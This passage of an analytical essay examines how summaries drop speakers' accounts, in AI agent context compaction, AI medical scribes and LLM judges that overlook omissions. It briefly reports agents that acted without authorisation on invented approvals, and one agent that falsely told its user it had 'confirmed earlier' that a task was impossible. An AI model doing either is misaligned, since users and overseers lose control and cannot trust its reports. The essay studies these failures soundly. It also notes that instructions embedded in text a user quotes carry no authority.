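The test constraints were all clear instructions, however, and real users are often less direct. The extractor is instructed to discard uncertain cases, so it might leave out "I'd be a bit happier if you checked with me first". The procedure, as Wang and colleagues describe it, adds constraints but never removes them. If a user says "don't delete anything" and later "fine, go ahead", the list could still contain the ban. An unnecessary request for permission is better than an unwanted deletion, but the list would still omit part of what the user said.

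### Keeping the user's own words

Another approach is to summarise the assistant's replies and tool results but keep the user's messages word for word. *feat: context compaction*, the Codex developers' note introducing the feature, describes a new context made of all the previous user messages plus a summary. Tirmazi and colleagues, who examined a later version, write only that the summary replaces the history. Either they left out the retained user messages or the design had changed.

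Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a summary that replaces all the older turns, including the user's. Developers can keep recent turns word for word or write their own summarising prompt. Keeping recent turns preserves what the user said last, which also survived best in CONPACT. A condition the user set at the start of a long job would still survive only if the summary included it.

UK AISI's summary method does roughly the reverse. It keeps the messages that set the task and summarises what follows, so it protects a condition in the opening request but not one the user adds later. Yue's instruction began "Check this inbox too", which suggests it wasn't her first message.

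Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* describes a limit on the number of stored messages that never removes the user's messages, but a separate compaction process still replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. Users can read the latest summary and may notice if a condition is missing. They can't check the compacted item in OpenAI's documentation this way because it is encrypted and not meant for people to read, although the compacted history can also include some earlier messages unchanged.

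Exact wording matters most when a tool has to search for it. tianpan.co's *The Compaction Strategy That Summarized Away the User's Original Question* describes a customer who asked why a particular invoice had been charged twice. The summary mentioned a duplicate charge in early April but not the invoice number. The agent's later searches found nothing, and it told the customer there was no sign of double billing.

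Keeping every user message takes space, especially when users write a lot or paste long documents. It takes less space in agent work, where users say little. The tool conversations in CONPACT averaged about nine user messages, compared with 257 in the chats.

A user's words can also lose their meaning when the assistant's words are removed. "Yes, do that" is useless if the summary has dropped the proposal it answered. Wang and colleagues' extractor reads the assistant's previous message for this reason.

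Shortening a user's message can cause trouble too. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, piloted a method that cut the user's first request short without marking the cut. In five of ten runs, GPT-6.1 Terra stopped to ask the user to finish the message.

In their main experiment, Woolford and Suzuki restarted one coding session many times from just before its first compaction. With their method, which keeps all the user's messages and the agent's visible remarks word for word, the agent continued with its original plan in 24 of 35 runs, compared with 13 of 35 with Pi's ordinary summary. With GPT-6.1 Terra, the agent did so in 14 of 20 runs using a version of their method that couldn't recover the agent's earlier reasoning, and in none using the ordinary summary.

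This doesn't show that keeping the user's messages helps. The session was still on the user's first request, so the agent's own remarks probably made most of the difference. No published study appears to have compared methods that differ only in whether they keep the user's words.

### Worries, changes of mind and refusals

Much of what a user says isn't an instruction. Suppose someone asks an assistant to reorganise her files and mentions that she is nervous about the tax folder because she once lost it. A careful assistant would back up that folder first. If the assistant summarised the conversation as a list of constraints, it would probably leave out her worry, because the worry isn't a request.

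The closest evidence on worries comes from *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026), which compares a memory of extracted facts with a search of the original transcript. The extracted facts worked better for questions about values, such as a customer's plan or renewal date. The transcript worked better when the answer depended on how someone had phrased something, such as what a customer was unhappy about. The study doesn't test whether an assistant takes a complaint into account when nobody asks about it.

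*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) has the closest figures on changes of mind. After three rounds of compaction, each followed by another conversation of similar length, models retained 62% of users' general preferences about how to work but only 36% of what the study calls procedural corrections. Corrections are somewhat like changes of mind, but losing a change of mind can be worse, because if the summary keeps the original request and drops the revised one, the assistant will confidently do what the user no longer wants.

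In Salle and colleagues' sessions, summaries dropped 37% of limits on what to change. That figure is the best available guide to how summaries handle refusals, but it doesn't cover a user who turns down something the assistant has proposed. Woolford and Suzuki collected complaints from users whose assistants had returned to rejected ideas, acted on plans still awaiting approval, or confused who had said what. These complaints don't show how common the problems are.

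In other cited research, agents' summaries contained approvals that nothing in the conversation supported, and the agents then took unauthorised actions. Such summaries replace the user's refusal or silence with consent.

The assistant may then mistake a claim in the summary for something it established itself. In Woolford and Suzuki's session, the agent had found a way to do exactly what the user asked, but 26 of the 35 ordinary summaries included the unqualified claim that this was impossible. In one run, the agent then wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no way to do it, which a user would have little reason to doubt.

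No published study appears to have measured directly how often compaction loses a user's worry, change of mind or refusal of a proposal.

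## What a faithful summary owes each speaker

Nobody can count omissions without some idea of what a summary should have included. There are at least four standards for deciding this. A summary could be faithful if:

1. it says nothing false
2. it serves its reader's purpose
3. each speaker would accept it as a fair statement of their own account
4. a reader would make the same decisions as after the full conversation.

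The first two come from published work. Most automated checks of AI notes apply the first by comparing a note's statements with the transcript. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* (Ursin and Salloch, 2026) argues for something like the second, because different readers need different information from a note.

The third and fourth are new formulations, though both resemble published work. The third is close to *Clinician as editor*, which treats the patient as a co-author of the note and asks doctors to edit "with all authors in mind". The fourth resembles the theory of Tirmazi and colleagues, in which a summary is adequate if someone can answer later questions from it. Wake and colleagues came close to testing it when they compared a model's verdicts on full transcripts with its verdicts on summaries.

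### The dizziness note under each standard

The scribe's note read, "Dizziness, attributed to new tablet. Non-adherent. Bloods requested. Continue, review in two weeks." It nearly meets the first standard, that every phrase be true, and would meet it if "attributed to" were changed to "patient suspects". But this standard doesn't cover what a summary leaves out, so a blank note, or one that said only "Dizziness", would also meet it.

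A stricter standard would rule out false impressions as well as false statements. The word "Continue", placed where it reads as a reprimand, would then count against the note. But different readers form different impressions from the same words, so applying this standard requires some idea of who is reading.

Under the second standard, the note is adequate for billing but not for the two-week review. Ursin and Salloch point out that writing for one reader can exclude another. A note precise enough for colleagues may be no use to the patient, and one she can follow may lose medical precision. So this standard applies only once somebody has chosen the reader, and with an AI scribe that person may be whoever wrote the template.

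The word "non-adherent" alone would probably make the patient reject the note, so the note fails the third standard. She and her clinician might both accept this version: "Dizzy. Suspects new tablet but unsure; skips some doses for fear of falling. Carer for husband. Prefers to stop until cause known. Possible causes tablet or dehydration. Bloods requested. Advised to continue, review in two weeks." It has 36 words instead of 13 and is still quick to read.

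However, a speaker's acceptance of a summary isn't a reliable sign that it's fair. People often agree with poor summaries of what they said, as the Spanish psychiatric patient did when her doctor called her a shop assistant. They may also reject a fair summary because it embarrasses them.

*Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* (Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen, 2025) describes a similar difficulty in deciding whether a doctor has treated a patient's word unjustly. Some published cases rest only on the patient's complaint and others only on an observer's opinion, with no rule for what happens when the two disagree. In one observed case, a woman called out in pain while a doctor stitched her after childbirth, and he told her he was nearly finished. The observer thought he had ignored her. Nielsen and colleagues respond that he may have judged that an injection would hurt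 more than one last stitch, but nobody reports having asked him or the woman.

They recommend studying both the patient's experience and the doctor's possible prejudices. A test of summaries could likewise ask the speaker what is wrong with the summary, then have someone else check that objection against the transcript. The objection would count if the transcript supported it.

Researchers could apply the fourth standard by giving one group of clinicians the transcript and another the note, then telling both that the dizziness has gone. Clinicians with the transcript would probably ask whether she had kept taking the tablet. Those with the note might ask too, since it mentions missed doses, but they would have less reason to. If the two groups treated her differently, the note would fail the standard, whether the cause was an omission, a lost hedge or the word "non-adherent".

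This standard's weakness is its dependence on the reader's habits. If a clinician would ignore her wish to stop even after hearing her say it, a note can omit the wish and still pass. The standard also requires someone to guess which decisions the note will be used for. It works best together with the third standard, which detects omissions of things her clinician would have ignored, while the fourth detects omissions that change what happens to her.

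### Lettuce and elbows

A doctor quoted by the philosophers Carel and Kidd said that patients make irrelevant remarks like "when I eat lettuce my elbow hurts", and that he has to listen for the important parts and ignore the rest. Nielsen and colleagues agree with him. They argue that a doctor who deliberately ignores the remark about lettuce because it is irrelevant to the problem is using medical training. In their view, this isn't testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, which comes from unintended prejudice.

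This is a good argument for judging summaries by their purpose. Much of what people say to doctors has no bearing on their care and doesn't belong in a referral letter. Ursin and Salloch add that notes rarely included small talk even before AI scribes. They worry more that people will learn what a scribe records and stop saying anything else.

An omission can also harm a speaker without wronging them. Della Croce (2023), in *Epistemic Injustice and Nonmaleficence*, uses a distinction from medical ethics between harming somebody and harming them wrongfully. A surgeon who amputates a leg with the patient's consent harms the patient, but not wrongfully. The comparison with notes is imperfect because patients rarely get to consent to an omission.

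The problem with the relevance argument is that the person who judges relevance usually also writes the record, so if a doctor judges wrongly, the note contains no trace of the mistake. Suppose a patient mentions the elbow to three doctors in three years and none of them writes it down. Each decision was reasonable, but the notes won't show that the complaint keeps coming back. Nielsen and colleagues themselves say that doctors should want to hear as many details as possible, in case one turns out to matter.

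Medical expertise also covers only part of an account. The dizzy woman's doctor knows better than she does whether the tablet can cause dizziness, but she knows better what she fears and what she would rather do. Ursin and Salloch want doctors to keep their authority over what counts as relevant in the record and want to protect patients' stories from selective summarising. They give no rule for cases where the doctor leaves the story out.

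Raters using the PDQI-9, a questionnaire on the quality of medical notes, judge a note's thoroughness partly by whether it covers the issues important to the patient. If the patient's fear of falling was important to her, a note that omits it isn't thorough by this standard, even if the doctor thinks it irrelevant. But raters have to guess what was important to her unless somebody asks her, and they may disagree with one another in any case.

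A doctor can also be at fault without being prejudiced. Della Croce describes inadvertent negligence, in which a doctor carelessly exposes a patient to a risk without meaning to. Della Croce applies the idea to prejudiced disbelief, but it could also cover careless omissions. A doctor who never wonders why the woman misses doses hasn't necessarily done her an injustice in Fricker's sense, yet the next doctor may draw the wrong conclusion from the note.

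The relevance argument therefore justifies leaving out the lettuce but not the fear of falling, which matters even on narrowly medical grounds because it explains the missed doses. Her husband is a harder case, since he has nothing to do with the cause of her dizziness but would lose his carer if she fell. A reasonable compromise would be to include whatever either speaker treated as relevant. Her husband would then belong in the note if she gave him as a reason for wanting to stop the tablet, but probably not if she mentioned him only while finding her coat.

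### How much space each speaker should get

A summary can give speakers almost equal space and still be unfair to one of them. The dizziness note uses six of its thirteen words for what the patient reported and seven for what the clinician decided, yet it loses most of her account and much less of the clinician's.

With more speakers, it becomes unclear what should be equal. Suppose twelve people discuss moving their clinic to a new building. Eleven are in favour, mostly because the rent is lower. One is against it because the new building's only lift shuts down at six and several of her evening patients use wheelchairs. She speaks for three of the meeting's thirty minutes, and the summary is limited to 120 words.

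| Rule | Words for the eleven in favour | Words for the one against |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space for each speaker | 110 | 10 |
| Space in proportion to speaking time | 108 | 12 |
| Equal space for each position | 60 | 60 |
| As much space as each position needs | about 15 | about 25 |

An instruction to be fair to everyone is ambiguous because it could mean treating people equally or treating positions equally, and the results are very different. A lone objector might get ten words if space is divided equally among speakers, but sixty if it is divided equally between the two sides. Ten words are enough for "One objected because the lift stops at six" and a mention of wheelchairs. Sixty would mean padding her objection, and a reader might think the meeting was evenly split.

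Giving each view space in proportion to how many people hold it makes sense when readers need those numbers, as when a council holds a public consultation to find out how many people support a plan. But even there, one person's point that the plan is illegal matters more than forty people's approval of its colour. Dividing space by speaking time also favours whoever talks most.

Giving each view the space it takes to explain works best for minority views. The eleven supporters said much the same thing, so their case is short. The objector's case takes longer to explain because it has more parts. A manager who knows about the wheelchairs might move the evening sessions or ask the landlord about the lift. The other 80 words can go to decisions and tasks, or the summary can be shorter.

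Somebody still has to judge what each position needs, which brings back the problem of relevance. To limit the effect of a poor judgment, the summary could state each position, its main reason and what its supporters want before it gives any position a second reason. It should also give the number of people who hold each position, so that readers don't mistake a detailed objection for a popular one.

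### A false claim and a secret

Nielsen and colleagues retell a case from a psychiatric ward where a young man said he was related to the Soviet leader of the day. Staff believed this was a delusion, but it was true. Writing that he "says he is related to the Soviet leader" would have been accurate either way. If staff had instead written that he "has a delusion that he is related to the Soviet leader", other doctors might have repeated the error for years.

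Attributing the claim to him would also have left the staff free to add their doubts and the reasons for them. But attribution may not be enough when the summariser knows a claim is false. If somebody tells a meeting that the budget has doubled when it has risen by a tenth, a reader who wasn't there could easily believe it. The summary should keep the claim, because other people responded to it, and add the correct figure as a note from the summariser. Silently correcting the speaker would be worse, since the argument that followed would no longer make sense.

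The third and fourth standards can conflict when a patient wants something kept out of the record. Including it fails the third because she wouldn't accept the note, but omitting it may fail the fourth because the next doctor could decide differently without that information.

Blease, Salmi and colleagues (2021), in *Patients, clinicians and open notes*, argue for letting patients read their notes online. But they accept that a clinic may temporarily block access if a patient says she would be in danger if a controlling partner read them. This protects her without removing anything from the record. *Clinician as editor* says doctors should take some disclosures out of an AI draft. Ursin and Salloch suggest that software should, within reason, let patients pause the recording or ask for revisions. They also think some conversations, such as those about a crisis or the end of life, may justify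 sparser notes.

A patient's claim to have her account recorded is her own, so she should usually be able to give it up. Suppose she drinks heavily and asks her doctor not to write it down. A later doctor, unaware of her drinking, might prescribe a sedative that is dangerous with alcohol. The risk is mostly hers to take, provided her own doctor has explained it, but her wishes would count for less if keeping the secret endangered a child.

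Sometimes a note can include a warning without the history behind it. "Speak to me before prescribing sedatives" protects the patient and reveals little. "Some history left out at patient's request" is more transparent about the omission, but a controlling partner who read it would know there was something to ask about.

### When one side asks for the summary

Suppose a tenant pastes a long exchange with her landlord into an AI assistant and asks for a summary. She says the heating has been off for three weeks. He says he sent an engineer twice and nobody was in. Only the tenant is the assistant's user, so it isn't obvious what the assistant owes the landlord.

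OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier edition of the company's public rules for its models, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of developers who build on its models, then the user's. Text that a user quotes has no authority by default. If the landlord's message told the assistant how to summarise it, the assistant should ignore that instruction. But a person with no right to instruct the assistant may still have a right to be reported fairly.

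OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover, which would include many summaries. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of the new edition. By default, models should approach questions objectively. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

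For the tenant, this seems to mean that a request to "summarise this" should produce both sides, even if the model predicts that she would prefer only her own. The model could properly give only her side if she asked it to "set out my case". Under the Spec, models should also act with care, which includes considering the circumstances of people their work affects, and the landlord is plausibly one of them.

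According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, an earlier edition of the Spec prohibited steering users by selectively emphasising or omitting key perspectives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the rule has probably survived in some form. But the rule protects the user from being misled, and the tenant already knows what her landlord said. Her summary could instead mislead the housing officer, who receives it and never reads the exchange.

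Accurate labelling would solve much of this problem. A summary of only the tenant's side would mislead readers if it were headed "Summary of the dispute", but not if it were headed "The tenant's account".

In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the new edition also warns against "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may help a user think a decision through, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what she will decide as a decision she has already made. If the tenant says she is wondering whether to withhold rent, the summary shouldn't record that she plans to. AI scribes have made the same mistake with clinicians' suggestions.

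Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. The version published in January 2026 nevertheless explicitly tells Claude not to create false impressions deliberately, even through technically true statements or selective framing. This would rule out a summary designed to make the landlord look negligent, but it wouldn't clearly cover one that left out the engineer for brevity.

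Neither company's principles determine how much space the landlord should get, or whether the engineer's visits belong in a three-line summary. They also don't settle what an assistant should do if the tenant asks for a neutral summary and then tells it to delete the visits. The landlord's disagreement wouldn't be decisive by itself, because OpenAI says in *our approach to the model spec* that it wants models to follow the applicable instructions even when some people might disagree with the result. OpenAI also says that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so the summary the tenant gets may not match what these rules call for.

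The rules are clearer about what an assistant owes its own user. Under the 2025 Model Spec, an instruction normally stands until a later message of equal rank contradicts it or makes it irrelevant. If the user may have changed the subject, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. "Don't delete anything until I confirm" should therefore still apply after any compaction. But according to the same document, ChatGPT cuts very long conversations down to the newest and most relevant parts, and users may not know which parts the model can still see. The software could therefore remove an instruction, leaving the model unable to follow it, without the user knowing.

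### Letting speakers correct the summary

Speakers could help decide what a summary should include if they could read and correct it. Health systems already let many patients read what clinicians write about them. In 2012 the Swedish region of Uppsala gave adults online access to their clinical notes. Physicians there objected so strongly that opponents reported the project to nine authorities, according to Blease and colleagues. By the end of 2018 every Swedish region offered access, and by 2021 more than 4.5 million people had used it, in a population of about 10 million. In the United States, a federal rule has required providers since April 2021 to give patients immediate electronic access to their notes on request, unless withholding a note would substantially reduce a risk of harm.

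Many clinicians in both countries expected patients to become confused or anxious if they read their notes. Blease and colleagues cite research that instead found benefits, such as patients being more engaged in their care and remembering their treatment plans better. These findings support giving patients access, but they don't show how often patients find part of their own account missing, or whether anybody then adds it.

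American privacy rules also let patients ask for a correction. A provider can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, and the patient can then add a statement of disagreement to the record. A provider might consider the dizziness note accurate, but could hardly consider it complete.

*Clinician as editor* reports that when patients can read their notes, some clinicians give less detail, some leave out the list of possible diagnoses to avoid worrying patients, and some keep fuller "ghost charts" that patients can't see. A British doctor quoted by Blease and colleagues expected to leave out unlikely diagnoses that still needed checking. A clinician who did the same in the dizziness note could leave out the remark about dehydration. The patient's right to read the note would then protect her account but make the clinician's less complete.

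Patients may also forget what they should be checking for. Ursin and Salloch cite research in which patients immediately forgot up to 80% of the medical information their doctors gave them. People may remember their own words better than their doctors', but few could list everything they said a week ago.

Ursin and Salloch propose a "contestability window", a limited period in which the software keeps a record of the patient's own words, if the patient consents. People could check the note against this record before the software deleted it. Ursin and Salloch favour a limit because a stored transcript is a target for hackers, a company might reuse it to train its products, and a lawyer might exploit any difference between it and the final note.

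A right of correction also needs a limit on what each speaker can change. The dizzy woman should be able to replace "non-adherent" with her reason for missing doses, but neither she nor the clinician should be able to delete the clinician's advice to continue or her objection to it just because they disagree. If they remember the conversation differently, the note can include both versions under their names. The same rule would suit meeting minutes, where opponents might otherwise use corrections to restart the argument.

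The wording of a request for corrections probably matters too. "What have I left out?" is harder to answer with a polite yes than "Is that right?" Checking with the patient before the visit ends, as Weiner and colleagues propose, would also avoid much of the memory problem and include patients who never log in to read their notes.

AI assistants could make their summaries much easier to correct, because the user is often still there when compaction happens. After each compaction, the software could show the user a short list of the instructions, refusals and worries that the assistant is still working from. A user who had asked only for suggestions about her inbox could then see "Plan: delete promotional emails" and correct it before the assistant deleted anything.

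## How to test whose account a summary keeps

Measuring how often summaries lose a speaker's account requires checking a great many of them. The usual shortcut is an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. It reads the transcript and the summary and reports any faults. But these judges are much better at finding false statements than omissions, and most of the faults in the dizzy woman's note were omissions.

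### Why judges overlook omissions

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper to the census of AI scribes by Fox and colleagues, measured the difference in August 2026. The team made 495 pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single fault. The flawed note had a fact added or altered in 202 pairs and lacked the main statement of a fact in the other 293.

Eight versions of an LLM judge then scored the notes. They differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no answer or a mark out of ten, and whether it was asked once or eight times. The researchers measured how often the flawed note got the worse score, counting a tie as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The results were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

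Omissions are harder to detect in real use, because there is no perfect copy of the note to compare against. None of the eight versions could usefully distinguish notes with an omission from sound ones when given one note at a time.

When a note omits something, a judge has no sentence to check against the transcript. The paper cites earlier work in which models compared two versions of a document and were far worse at spotting deletions than insertions. Markers showing where text had been removed restored much of the lost performance, but nobody can add them to a real note without already knowing what it lacks.

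Changing the judge's instructions or giving it more room to reason helped only a little. The team's commercial judge had an instruction saying that omissions were not errors, and deleting it didn't help. Explicitly asking for omissions doubled the detection rate to 26%, but that judge also flagged 12% of sound notes. More room to reason raised one judge's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, still well below its score on false content. These results come mainly from one family of models. A judge from another family showed the same gap but caught about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms, so the choice of model matters too.

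### Listing the facts first

A judge detects omissions better when it has a list of facts to look for. In the team's main method, a model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note. It then removes weak or repeated facts and grades the importance of the rest. The judge checks whether each fact is in the note, and the software flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing. The team also tested a single prompt that tells a model to make the list and check the note against it.

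| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Sound notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge giving marks out of ten | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best judge answering yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| List of facts, checked one by one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods miss most of the flawed notes. The single prompt catches more of them but returns only a score, while the longer method identifies the missing fact.

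The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement, and asking a separate question about each item accounts for the rest. Averaging the answers loses much of this improvement. In one part of the test, sound notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The gap is small because one missing fact in 38 barely changes an average.

Both methods missed nearly all the facts that were omitted from one part of the note but kept in another. The longer method caught none of the 57 such omissions, and the single prompt caught four. The remaining mention was usually under a different heading, for example in the clinician's reasoning instead of the patient's history. This might not matter to someone checking only for completeness, but it can make the patient's claim read as the clinician's. A test of accounts therefore has to check both whether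 a claim appears and whose claim it appears to be.

The researchers who designed the longer method sell evaluation tools. A physician agreed with that method on all ten notes where it disagreed with an ordinary judge, but the physician is one of the authors. Both methods also raised many more alarms on real scribes' notes. They flagged 22% and 44% of the notes in which the census had confirmed no omission, though some of those alarms may be correct because the census was so strict.

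Researchers at Stanford have independently found that checking a summary against a list works, though they chose what goes on the list differently. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on hospital records and clinicians' summaries of them to predict which sentences a clinician would carry over. Another model then checks whether an AI summary covers the 100 highest-ranked sentences. Two clinicians reviewed 250 of the omissions it flagged. At least one of them confirmed 56.4%, and both confirmed 28.4%. When a language model ranked the sentences instead, those figures were 33.2% and 6.8%.

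This is good evidence that past summaries are a better guide to what clinicians consider important than a language model's opinion. They are less helpful for the patient's account, because a model trained on them also learns what clinicians habitually leave out.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, November 2026) changes a detail in the source and measures how far this lowers the probability a model assigns to the existing summary, without asking a judge for an opinion. In one example, a meeting transcript says that nearly three quarters of primary schools did well, and the test changes this to two thirds. The probability should fall further if the summary includes the figure.

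They tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where the missing facts included reasons for decisions and qualifications. It told the summaries apart with a score of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. But rewording the transcript also affected the result, and the score fell to about 0.6 after they adjusted for that. Someone also has to choose which fact to test, so the method can't determine what a speaker's account contains.

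### Why the clinician's note can't be the answer key

Clinicians' notes can themselves differ from the conversations they record, so they are a flawed standard for judging an AI summary, even though using them would be simpler. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against their transcripts. All 98 differed in at least one way that could affect the patient's care or somebody's understanding of it. The British notes averaged 10.7 such differences and the American notes 7.1.

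Missing facts were the most common problem, but in 163 places a note stated something with more certainty than the speaker had. One clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion", meaning a bruise, and the note recorded a definite diagnosis. A scribe that kept the "I think" would lose marks because its summary wouldn't match that note, which serves as the answer key.

The 100% figure is less damning than it sounds, because a model did the checking by a strict standard and the British notes were meant to be brief. But even if half the differences were trivial, the notes would be a poor benchmark for judging omissions or certainty.

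Clinicians' notes also contain things that nobody said. Hossain and colleagues broke therapists' notes into 862 claims and found that the transcripts supported fewer than half of them. Therapists had watched how patients walked, measured how far, and written it down. A scribe working from audio can't recover these observations, but a comparison with the therapist's note would count each one as an omission.

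The answer key therefore has to come from the conversation. Extracting one automatically seems feasible. When a model listed the facts in 27 invented consultations, it recovered 646 of the 650 that the human authors had listed. But the model was told to list clinically decisive content, so this doesn't show that it would include a worry mentioned in passing.

### What existing instruments show about speakers

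Several scribe studies used the PDQI-9, a questionnaire in which a reader rates a note from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities: whether it is up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent. Only thoroughness directly concerns the patient's account. A note that lost two points for leaving out most of what mattered to the patient, but was otherwise perfect, would still score 43 out of 45.

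Another item favours the clinician. According to *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, a note is "synthesised" if it reflects its author's understanding of the patient's condition and ability to plan care. No item assesses whether the note reflects the patient's understanding. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* quotes a description of the PDQI-9 as "not designed to assess the presence or absence of specific note components". The researchers in that study saw this as a strength because it lets them use the same form in many specialties, but it's a serious weakness for comparing speakers. In the study by Weiner and colleagues, notes scored well on most of these qualities even though, by the researchers' count, the notes left out most of the issues patients raised.

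Raters can also seem to agree more than they do. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, two groups of raters scored 55 notes, and their thoroughness scores were never more than a point apart. But their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If nearly every note gets a 4 or a 5, two raters can easily score within a point of each other without agreeing on which notes are better.

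DIAL-SUMMER, Ramnath and colleagues' list of errors in dialogue summaries, focuses much more on speakers. Five of its ten categories cover events in the wrong order, wrongly linked facts, remarks nobody made, explanations from outside the conversation, and missing details of any kind. The other five are more useful for testing whose account a summary keeps. The table shows how well two LLM judges detected those five, where 50% is chance.

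| Error | What it means | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed turn | The summary doesn't mention a speaker's turn | 83% | 60% |
| Speaker misattribution | It gives one speaker's words to another | 71% | 73% |
| Viewpoint distortion | It presents a speaker's claim as fact | 78% | 57% |
| Changed meaning | It exaggerates or otherwise alters a remark | 55% | 52% |
| Speaker identity bias | It assumes a speaker's sex, race or similar | Not tested | Not tested |

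The last error never occurred in their summaries, probably because the speakers were called only "Human" and "Assistant".

GPT-5 scored 83% on missed turns, but the task made judges consider each turn of the conversation separately, which is another way of checking items from a list. The score therefore may not contradict the finding that judges overlook omissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly on the same task, so a list doesn't guarantee good detection. Newer models may do better on all of these tests.

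DIAL-SUMMER would find several faults in the dizziness note, including the change from "skips some doses" to "non-adherent". But it might not count a missed turn. If the woman said everything in one turn, the word "Dizziness" would be enough to acknowledge it, and her fear, her husband and her wish to stop would count only as missing details. The categories also don't record whose details are missing, so a summary that dropped five of the patient's points would get the same result as one that dropped five of the clinician's.

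### A test that keeps the speakers apart

No published test appears to combine these parts to compare speakers. The following proposal for testing AI assistants is new and untried.

1. List what each speaker said from the transcript alone, before anyone sees the summary. Give each fact, reason, doubt or wish its own entry, with the speaker's name and the words that support it.
2. Ask each speaker to grade the importance of every item, including the other speaker's. Have an independent person grade them too, using written rules.
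3. For each item, ask three separate questions. Is it in the summary? Could a reader tell whose claim it is? Does it sound as sure as it did in the conversation?
4. List every request that still applied when the conversation ended, and every one that the speaker had withdrawn. Check that the summary keeps the former and doesn't revive the latter.
5. Repeat the test with matched conversations in which the speakers have changed order or identity.
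6. Report each speaker's results separately, along with the length of the summary.

Speakers should do their grading soon after the conversation and before they see the summary, because a fluent summary may influence what they think they said. This is easy to arrange with actors or volunteers, but it may be impossible with old recordings, and someone else would then have to guess what mattered to each speaker.

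Rebuilding each person's speech from the summary, as Cunningham and colleagues did for parliamentary debates, tests whether the summary attributes statements to the right person. Comparing the original and the summary side by side, as Belem and colleagues did, tests whether it preserves how certain the speakers were. For standing requests, the test should also give the assistant a chance to break them and measure whether it still follows them (effective retention), because an assistant can keep an instruction in its summary and still ignore it.

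The test also needs to work in the other direction, checking each statement in the summary against the transcript. The method that listed facts and checked them one by one was worse than ordinary judges at noticing false content, because an invented remark doesn't remove anything from the list.

Existing ways of grading a fact's importance would miss part of a patient's account. *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023) presents MED-OMIT, an early method that lists facts from a medical conversation and weights them by how much they help a simulated diagnosis. The method would give some weight to the dizzy woman's missed doses, because they help a doctor judge whether the tablet is causing her dizziness. It would probably give none to what she said about her husband. This is a sensible way to find omissions that could mislead a doctor, but it can't show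 whether the note kept what mattered to her.

### Scoring the dizziness note

The table applies the test to the fictional consultation. The weights, which run from 1 to 3, are invented on the assumption that the woman cares most about falling, her husband and stopping the tablet, while the clinician cares most about the symptom, the drug and the plan.

| Item | Weight to patient | Weight to clinician | In the note? |
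|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient:** is dizzy | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Suspects the new tablet | 2 | 3 | Yes, but surer and without her name |
| Isn't sure about that | 1 | 1 | No |
| Skips some doses | 1 | 3 | Yes, as "non-adherent" |
| Fears falling | 3 | 2 | No |
| Cares for her husband | 3 | 1 | No |
| Would rather stop until they know the cause | 3 | 2 | No |
| **Clinician:** the tablet may be the cause | 2 | 2 | No |
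| Dehydration may be the cause | 1 | 2 | No |
| The clinic will test her blood | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| She should keep taking the tablet | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| They will review in two weeks | 1 | 2 | Yes |

The weighted scores below come from adding up the weights of the surviving items and dividing by the total for that speaker.

| Way of scoring | Patient | Clinician | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item counts equally | 3/7 (43%) | 3/5 (60%) | 17 points |
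| Weighted by importance to the patient | 5/15 (33%) | 6/9 (67%) | 33 points |
| Weighted by importance to the clinician | 9/15 (60%) | 8/12 (67%) | 7 points |
| Equal weights, unaltered items only | 1/7 (14%) | 3/5 (60%) | 46 points |

The gap nearly doubles if the patient decides how much each item matters and almost disappears if the clinician decides. A developer who reported only the clinician's weighting could accurately say that the note treated both speakers about equally well. The gap is largest when altered items don't count as kept, because "attributed to new tablet" and "non-adherent" both changed what the patient had said, while the note kept all three of the clinician's instructions unchanged.

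The scores also depend on which speaker gets credit for "attributed to new tablet". In the table, the patient gets the credit because they raised the idea first. Crediting both speakers would raise the clinician's unweighted score to 80% and the gap to 37 points. Anyone running the test would have to settle rules like this in advance, because otherwise they could choose the rule that gave the result they wanted.

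The consultation and the note were invented to illustrate the problem, so they aren't evidence about any real scribe. Even if they were real, one note would prove nothing. A scribe that picked six of these twelve items at random, with no preference for either speaker, would keep three or fewer of the patient's items exactly half the time.

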